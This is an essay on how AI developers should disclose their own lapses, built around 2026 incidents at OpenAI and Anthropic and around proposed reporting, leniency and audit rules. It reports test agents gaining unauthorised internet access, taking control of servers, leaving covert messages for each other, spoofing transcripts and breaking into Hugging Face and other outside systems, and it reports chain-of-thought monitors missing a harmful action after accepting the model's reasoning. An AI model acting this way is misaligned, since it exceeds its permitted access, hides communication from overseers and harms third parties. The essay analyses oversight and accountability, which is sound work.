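The correction gave researchers a much better account of the models, but other readers may have missed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still stressed the misconfigured connection and said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". A developer that corrects itself should therefore also add a dated note to the original post, because people will keep finding the old claim there. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends the edits that OpenAI and Hugging Face made to their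 accounts, because a dated correction records what each organisation knew and when. He thinks changing the claims silently would be the real failure.

### Which rule the developer broke

A useful admission quotes the rule the developer broke and describes what the developer did instead. "We fell short of our own high standards" names no rule, so nobody can check it. If the rule's wording is unclear, the developer can publish the wording along with its interpretation. When a lapse breaks no written rule, the developer can describe what it had intended to do, such as run a test offline.

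A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, shows what happens when an outsider raises the lapse first. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its latest risk report in either of two situations:

- Anthropic publicly deployed a model that it judged significantly more capable than those in the report.
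- Anthropic determined that a model in internal use could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". It then had 30 days to publish.

Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, the day the policy took effect. It published its risk discussion, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on April 7, when it announced the model. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late, because some outside companies had already been using the model for several weeks.

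The policy did not define public deployment. One commenter thought the term naturally meant that the general public could use the model, which they could not. Others replied that Anthropic's own system card had cited the public-deployment rule as its reason for publishing the discussion. If Anthropic counted its April release to selected organisations as public, its earlier release to launch partners such as Microsoft and Google would seem to be public too. This is a good argument that Anthropic broke the rule, though the undefined term leaves room for doubt.

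The 30-day rule is harder to apply. If Anthropic decided on February 24 that the model was in scope, the discussion was due around March 26 and came 12 days late. If it decided on March 8 or later, or never did, it missed no deadline. The policy didn't say when Anthropic had to decide. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which doesn't settle whether the increase was "significant". On April 2 the company reworded the test to compare a model with those in an earlier risk report, but by then the earliest possible deadline had passed.

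The post's author thought these details mattered little for the largest risks from AI, except as evidence of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. Another commenter complained that Anthropic often implies a commitment and then interprets it more narrowly. Anthropic does not appear to have answered publicly. It could have answered in three sentences by giving the date of its decision about internal use, defining public deployment, and saying whether it would apply the same definition next time.

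Anthropic's internal procedure for noncompliance doesn't require such an answer. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate, and document any corrective action. The officer had to update the board on substantial cases, and reports about the officer's own conduct could go to board members. None of these steps required Anthropic to tell the public about a report, even one that an investigation had confirmed.

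### How the developer found the lapse

How a lapse was discovered shows whether the developer's monitoring works. The developer usually knows on the first day how it was discovered, so it has little reason to leave this out. In a weak admission, the developer writes "we identified an issue" without saying who noticed it first or who had seen warning signs earlier.

OpenAI at first credited its own security team with the discovery. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 shows how much came before that:

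| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | The report describes no response at the time |
| June 27 | An alert, which they traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages | Took the server offline, fixed the known holes and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
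| July 19 | Another alert | Began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

By July 8 the agents had found a new way to leave one another messages, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the message board's significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should" in the accompanying blog post. "Should" implies that people made a mistake, while "could" means only that events might have gone differently. A developer that means "should" ought to write it in both documents, even if its lawyers prefer "could".

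### How widely the developer searched

A developer that finds one lapse ought to look for others like it, but a thorough search can take months. The developer can publish its admission after a narrow search if it explains what the search covered. The statement "We found no other incidents" is weak unless the developer also says how many records it searched, how it searched them, and what it would have counted as an incident.

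Anthropic's July search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic therefore found the gap by preparing for an outside review, before the review had produced any findings.

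Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

It is encouraging that the search found all four known incidents again, but four cases are a weak test. A search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The people who designed the search also knew what those four incidents looked like. The search is still much better evidence than only a statement that Anthropic had checked its records.

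### What harm followed and what nobody knows yet

Early estimates of harm are often wrong, so a developer has good reason to call its first figures provisional, but less reason to leave them out. In a weak admission, the developer describes the harm with adjectives such as "limited" instead of figures, or lists only harms that didn't happen.

In September Anthropic reported that 15 outside systems had installed Mythos 5's package, and that the model had used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believed that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. That is reassuring, but outsiders can check it more easily if they know the package's name. Hakan (2026) reports in *The recent Anthropic security incident* that a man named Boyd independently identified the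 package as "mlflow-ui" and apparently wrote this up around early August. Naming a package lets people check whether they installed it, without exposing a victim.

A developer should also list what it has not established and ideally say when it expects to have answers. In September Anthropic said that it had not studied the fourth incident in the same depth and had found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It also promised a separate analysis of a case that the UK AI Security Institute had reported. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported further details from the institute and Anthropic in late October, apparently from that follow-up. Forkast reported that Anthropic had also committed to releasing a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI incident within a week. Anthropic announced a public release in the September assessment,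 and if that was the first release, it was about a month late.

Critics complained that OpenAI's technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the staff's. It does quote at least one note, which an agent left for others on May 12: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI mostly paraphrased, so readers have to accept its interpretation. Anthropic's mistake in July was a misinterpretation, and by publishing the Mythos 5 transcript it gave others a chance to catch any further misinterpretations.

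The reasons for the staff's actions matter as much as the reasons for the models' behavior. The people on call on June 27 may not have seen the danger, may have lacked the authority to stop a test, or may have felt pressure to finish it. Each explanation would require a different remedy. A company may reasonably want to protect junior employees, and its lawyers will worry about how a court might use employees' words, but it can report the reasons without naming anyone. OpenAI said only that it was reviewing its response processes separately.

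### What will change

Some fixes, such as closing an open connection, can't wait. Changes to training deserve more caution, because a developer that announces them before it understands the cause of the lapse may be fixing the wrong thing. A statement like "We have strengthened our processes" is weak because no later event could show it to be false.

A fix is most convincing when the developer also reports a test of whether it would have worked. Anthropic ran its new safeguards on records of the incidents, and monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. This result is easier to believe because Anthropic also reported unflattering ones. Separate monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic rebuilt the scenario as a simulation,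 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

### Who outside may check

A developer that writes "We are working with independent experts" tells readers little unless it names the experts and explains what they can see and whether they can publish. It can publish a first post before anyone outside has checked it, as long as it discloses that. Waiting for a full review would have delayed Anthropic's disclosure by months.

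OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings about the Hugging Face breach, but the company was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. CrowdStrike may have done excellent work, but readers see its conclusions only through OpenAI's report. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research published their own account in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The same summary reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so even raw records need checking. They studied the agents, so outsiders have largely not examined the decisions of OpenAI's staff.

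METR does not appear to have published its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents by early December. The initial eight weeks, counted from the September announcement, ended in early November, though the two organisations can agree to extend them. METR published two other reports on Anthropic that autumn, which readers could easily mistake for the one on the incidents.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a document from August using only the document itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in that assessment,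 on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions, so readers at least know they can't check much of the reasoning.

A reviewer with limited independence can still disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) published its view that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A developer that allows this gives readers more reason to trust a favourable review later.

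### A short admission and a checklist

An admission can cover all these points briefly. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own in a short post, including the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models. It explained what the attackers had done, what it believed they had not reached, and that it had increased its spending on security. It also said that the post did not cover AI agents hacking outsiders during its tests. The post's main weakness is that it appeared on August 31, although the theft took place in March.

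A developer with a late test could write something like this invented example, dated March 17:

> We promise in our framework to run dangerous-capability tests every three months. The round due on March 1 finished on March 4, and an engineer noticed the delay on March 10. We checked all 14 earlier rounds and found one other that was a day late. We released no model during either delay. We don't yet know why the automatic reminder failed, and will publish the reason by April 15. Until then, a manager will confirm each deadline by hand. Our outside auditor has the test logs and may publish its findings without our approval.

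Readers can ask the same questions of any admission. The table applies them to OpenAI's technical report.

| Question | What OpenAI's report offers |
|---|---|
| When did the developer know, and when did it speak? | Clear dates, including embarrassing ones from before the breach |
| What rule or intention did it fail to follow? | A clear intention: the tests should have been isolated from the internet |
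| Who noticed first? | Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI's own alert came on July 19 |
| How widely did it search? | Detail on this breach and the weeks before it, but outside researchers revealed the German wiki takeover nine days later |
| What harm followed? | Specific figures, such as 41 compromised Hugging Face servers and four copied private code repositories |
| What is still unknown? | Why staff let the test continue on June 27 |
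| What has changed, and can anyone test it? | Named steps, such as removing Artifactory from the test environment and halting work on the main model involved |
| Who checked, and could they publish? | CrowdStrike worked through OpenAI's lawyers; METR and Redwood published separately |

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes a similar view of the 37-page document. IANS's security specialists thought the document exposed serious gaps in monitoring and governance but left open what standards and controls the industry should adopt. A reader can reasonably rely on OpenAI's report for what the agents did to Hugging Face. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop the next test in time, because that depends on the decisions the company has not explained.

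## Rules that would make candour cheaper or silence costlier

No law required OpenAI to explain those decisions. Several proposals from 2026 would require more of developers, and regulators in some other industries already make it less damaging to volunteer bad news. In terms of the break-even rule, such measures can encourage admissions by reducing what a developer loses by admitting a lapse (A), increasing the trust an admission earns (B), or making exposure more likely (p) or more damaging (E).

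### A wider duty to report

When every developer must report a type of incident, filing a report no longer singles out a company, and hiding the incident is itself a violation. The three state laws have little of this effect because they cover few incidents.

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI defines these narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and "compromise the third party’s confidential information". That definition covers the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had already admitted. It leaves out the attacks by OpenAI's agents on the company's own systems, which OpenAI disclosed five days after making the request, and the missing risk tiers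 that the Midas Project complained about in September.

California does not seem to have made this change by November, when the Carnegie report by Ziosi and her co-authors still listed better information on serious incidents among the state's needs.

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It keeps the state laws' four categories of critical safety incident but no longer requires death or injury for two of them. Developers would have to report any theft of a model's weights and any loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, as might many of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges. The bill does not define "loss of control", so developers could still argue about what counts.

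Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, would base the duty to report on what the government or the public could learn from a report. An incident would count if it was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or revealed a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but incidents involving neither could also qualify. They think short reports can cover many kinds of incident, while longer ones should be for the most serious. They also want regulators to be able to revise the list, because people learn less from a type of incident once they understand it.

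| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's request | FRONTIER Act | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Agents attack the developer's own systems | Unclear | No | Probably | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, nobody hurt | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training error exposes the chain of thought | No | No | No | Possibly |
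| Test three days late | No | No | No | Probably not |

A very broad duty to report could bury important reports under trivial ones. A duty that covers only what a developer learns also favours developers that don't look for problems. OpenAI's request would help with this because it would require developers to monitor their models. Arnold and Llerena similarly want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a developer can't avoid reporting by skipping the assessments.

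The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. The House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session on it in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But on September 16 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a vote on a bipartisan AI proposal, apparently this one, and said the vote might not come until next year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). No AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

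The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. IT之家's *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026) reports that, without a federal law, OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the basis of a national standard. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, California might no longer be able to make the change OpenAI requested.

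### Confidential and pooled reports

A confidential report lowers A because it creates no headlines. The state laws and the EU Code already use such reports, and the FRONTIER Act would too. However, the bill would let state attorneys general sign up to receive the reports, so a developer would be disclosing its lapses to officials who could sue it over violations.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that governments learn about problems "without punishing anyone for proactively uncovering issues". For incidents that need no emergency response, they would accept periodic reports, or a brief notice followed by a full account once the developer has dealt with the problem. They would also let the government warn other companies that might have the same vulnerability, so that warnings don't have to depend on a public post like OpenAI's.

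Aviation has a working precedent for protecting people who report their own lapses. US pilots report near misses in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Removing names would protect AI developers less. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few developers, so anyone who follows AI could guess which one had lost control of 700 agents.

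Confidential reporting can also replace some public admissions, as in the earlier numerical example. A regulator could still give the public some of that information by publishing each report once the developer has fixed the problem.

### Smaller penalties for prompt self-reporting

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act's penalties for breaking its reporting and verification rules include a safe harbour for a developer that quickly reports its own violation. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is harsher in one respect, because it counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A test that ran three days late could bring a fine of up to $3 million under the bill, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53 if California counted the delay as one violation.

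Let *F* be the fine for a violation that somebody else discovers and *f* the fine for one the developer reports. If fines are all that matters, the developer reports when

*f* < *p* × *F*.

Suppose *F* is $50,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%. Silence then costs $5,000 on average, so a developer would report if reporting cost it $4,000.

The best objection to leniency is that it weakens the incentive to be careful. If reporting cancelled the whole fine, a developer could save money by running its tests carelessly, then escape punishment by reporting each lapse that resulted. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a regulator can avoid most of this problem by setting *f* only slightly below *p* × *F*. In the example, a careless developer's expected fine falls from $5,000 to $4,000, so it still has nearly as much reason to run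 its tests on time. But regulators don't know *p*, and if they overestimate it, they will set *f* too high and receive no reports.

Conditions can address the rest of the objection. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, for example, can cancel the punitive part of a fine for a company that finds a violation through systematic checks. The company must report the violation within 21 days, before the regulator or another outsider would have found it, and generally fix it within 60 days. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm, and companies that committed the same or a closely related violation at the same site in the previous three years. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

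Under similar conditions, a developer that reported a late test and fixed its reminder system would qualify for leniency. OpenAI would not have qualified for the Hugging Face breach, because the victim found it first and suffered harm. If training errors were punishable, Anthropic might have received leniency for its first accidental exposure of the chain of thought but not for the later ones. An outside auditor could confirm the fix, so a promise to "strengthen processes" would not be enough.

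Some evidence suggests that policies that encourage disclosure don't just reward bad companies. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed environmental violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. These companies chose to disclose, so they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Leniency would do less for a developer that mainly fears lawsuits or damage to its reputation. California sued OpenAI under laws that apply to any business, and Rep. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would preserve such laws. Lower safety fines would not have prevented that lawsuit, nor should they have if the testing endangered other people. A safe harbour is therefore most useful for harmless deviations.

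### Larger penalties for concealment

Lawmakers can also punish concealment separately. If admitting a late test brings a $50,000 fine and a concealed one has a 10% chance of being exposed, the total fine for concealing it has to exceed $500,000 to make admission cheaper. At a 1% chance, it has to exceed $5 million, which is more than SB 53 allows for one violation. Cutting the fine for an admitted late test to $10,000 would lower that threshold to $1 million, so penalties for concealment work better when combined with lower fines for admission.

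Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers it covers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for omitting or misrepresenting material information in their response to an outside verifier's assessment. But the Act's general rule on false statements is weaker than California's. It covers only the report a developer publishes with a new model, and only statements the developer knows are false, so a false claim of full compliance in a blog post would not break it.

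A penalty for concealment also gives staff a reason to avoid finding out about lapses, since a company can't conceal what it doesn't know. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. If developers had to log every test when it ran, they would find it harder to claim they didn't know that one was late.

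The penalty should not apply to a developer that is still investigating. Anthropic took six days to publish after identifying its break-ins, and a rule that forced it to choose between a rushed explanation and a fine would have helped nobody. A short first notice, of the kind Arnold and Llerena suggest, would avoid that choice.

### Outside audits

Audits mainly raise p, including for lapses with no victim. Suppose a lapse has a 10% chance of leaking and an auditor has a separate 50% chance of finding and publishing it. The total chance of exposure is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55%, well above the 25% break-even point in the original example.

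California might have had audits before Illinois if Newsom had not vetoed SB 1047. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the veto a mistake after the Hugging Face breach.

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check:

| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
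| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |

The compliance auditor would have to describe and explain any "material deviations". That should cover a skipped round of tests but probably not a round that finished three days late. The verification organisation would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold them back. Officials could also challenge excessive redactions in its public reports.

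Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support licensed verifiers, arguing that the public knew about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is accurate for Anthropic but less so for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Freedman and Hadfield also expect verification to help insurers price the risks of AI. Freedman runs the nonprofit Fathom, which says it developed and championed this model of verification. Fathom takes no donations from frontier developers.

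The greatest danger is that verifiers will be too lenient with the companies that pay them. The largest developers would choose their own verifiers, and there are so few of them that losing one as a client could ruin a verifier. The bill forbids compliance auditors from accepting payment that depends on their results, and it requires rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give verifiers a form of leniency for early reporting, which the bill doesn't offer developers. However, verifiers would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which would remove one reason to be careful.

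Voluntary audits may come sooner. In September the White House signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the pledge to hire auditors just by signing a contract, so the accord won't raise p unless the audits examine past conduct and somebody publishes the results.

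California has a similar gap. The Carnegie report says the state needs to strengthen the outside evaluation on which its "trust but verify" approach depends. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, which gives them useful knowledge but also a stake in the outcome.

### Ratings that credit admissions

Organisations that rate AI developers on safety could encourage candour without new legislation. The simplest rule would deduct more points for a lapse that outsiders discover than for an equally serious one that the developer admits. The AI Safety Index has no such indicator.

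The deductions would have to be very unequal to get developers to admit lapses that are hard to detect. If raters took off 1 point for an admitted lapse and 3 for an exposed one, a developer that cared only about its score would admit a lapse only if the chance of exposure was above a third. For a late test with a 5% chance of exposure, the deduction for an exposed lapse would have to be more than 20 times the deduction for an admitted one. On the Index's four-point scale, that could mean taking off 0.1 for admitting the lapse and more than 2 if it was exposed, which would be a huge penalty for running a test three days late.

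Raters could avoid this problem by asking every developer for a yearly list of its deviations and an account of how it looked for them. A thorough search would earn the same credit whether or not it found anything, and a developer that didn't answer would get no credit. This would raise B for developers that look carefully and remove some of the advantage of silence.

Developers could fill their lists with trivial lapses or leave out the worst one. Raters would still have to judge separately how serious each lapse was, and they would need an auditor to confirm an empty list before giving it full credit.
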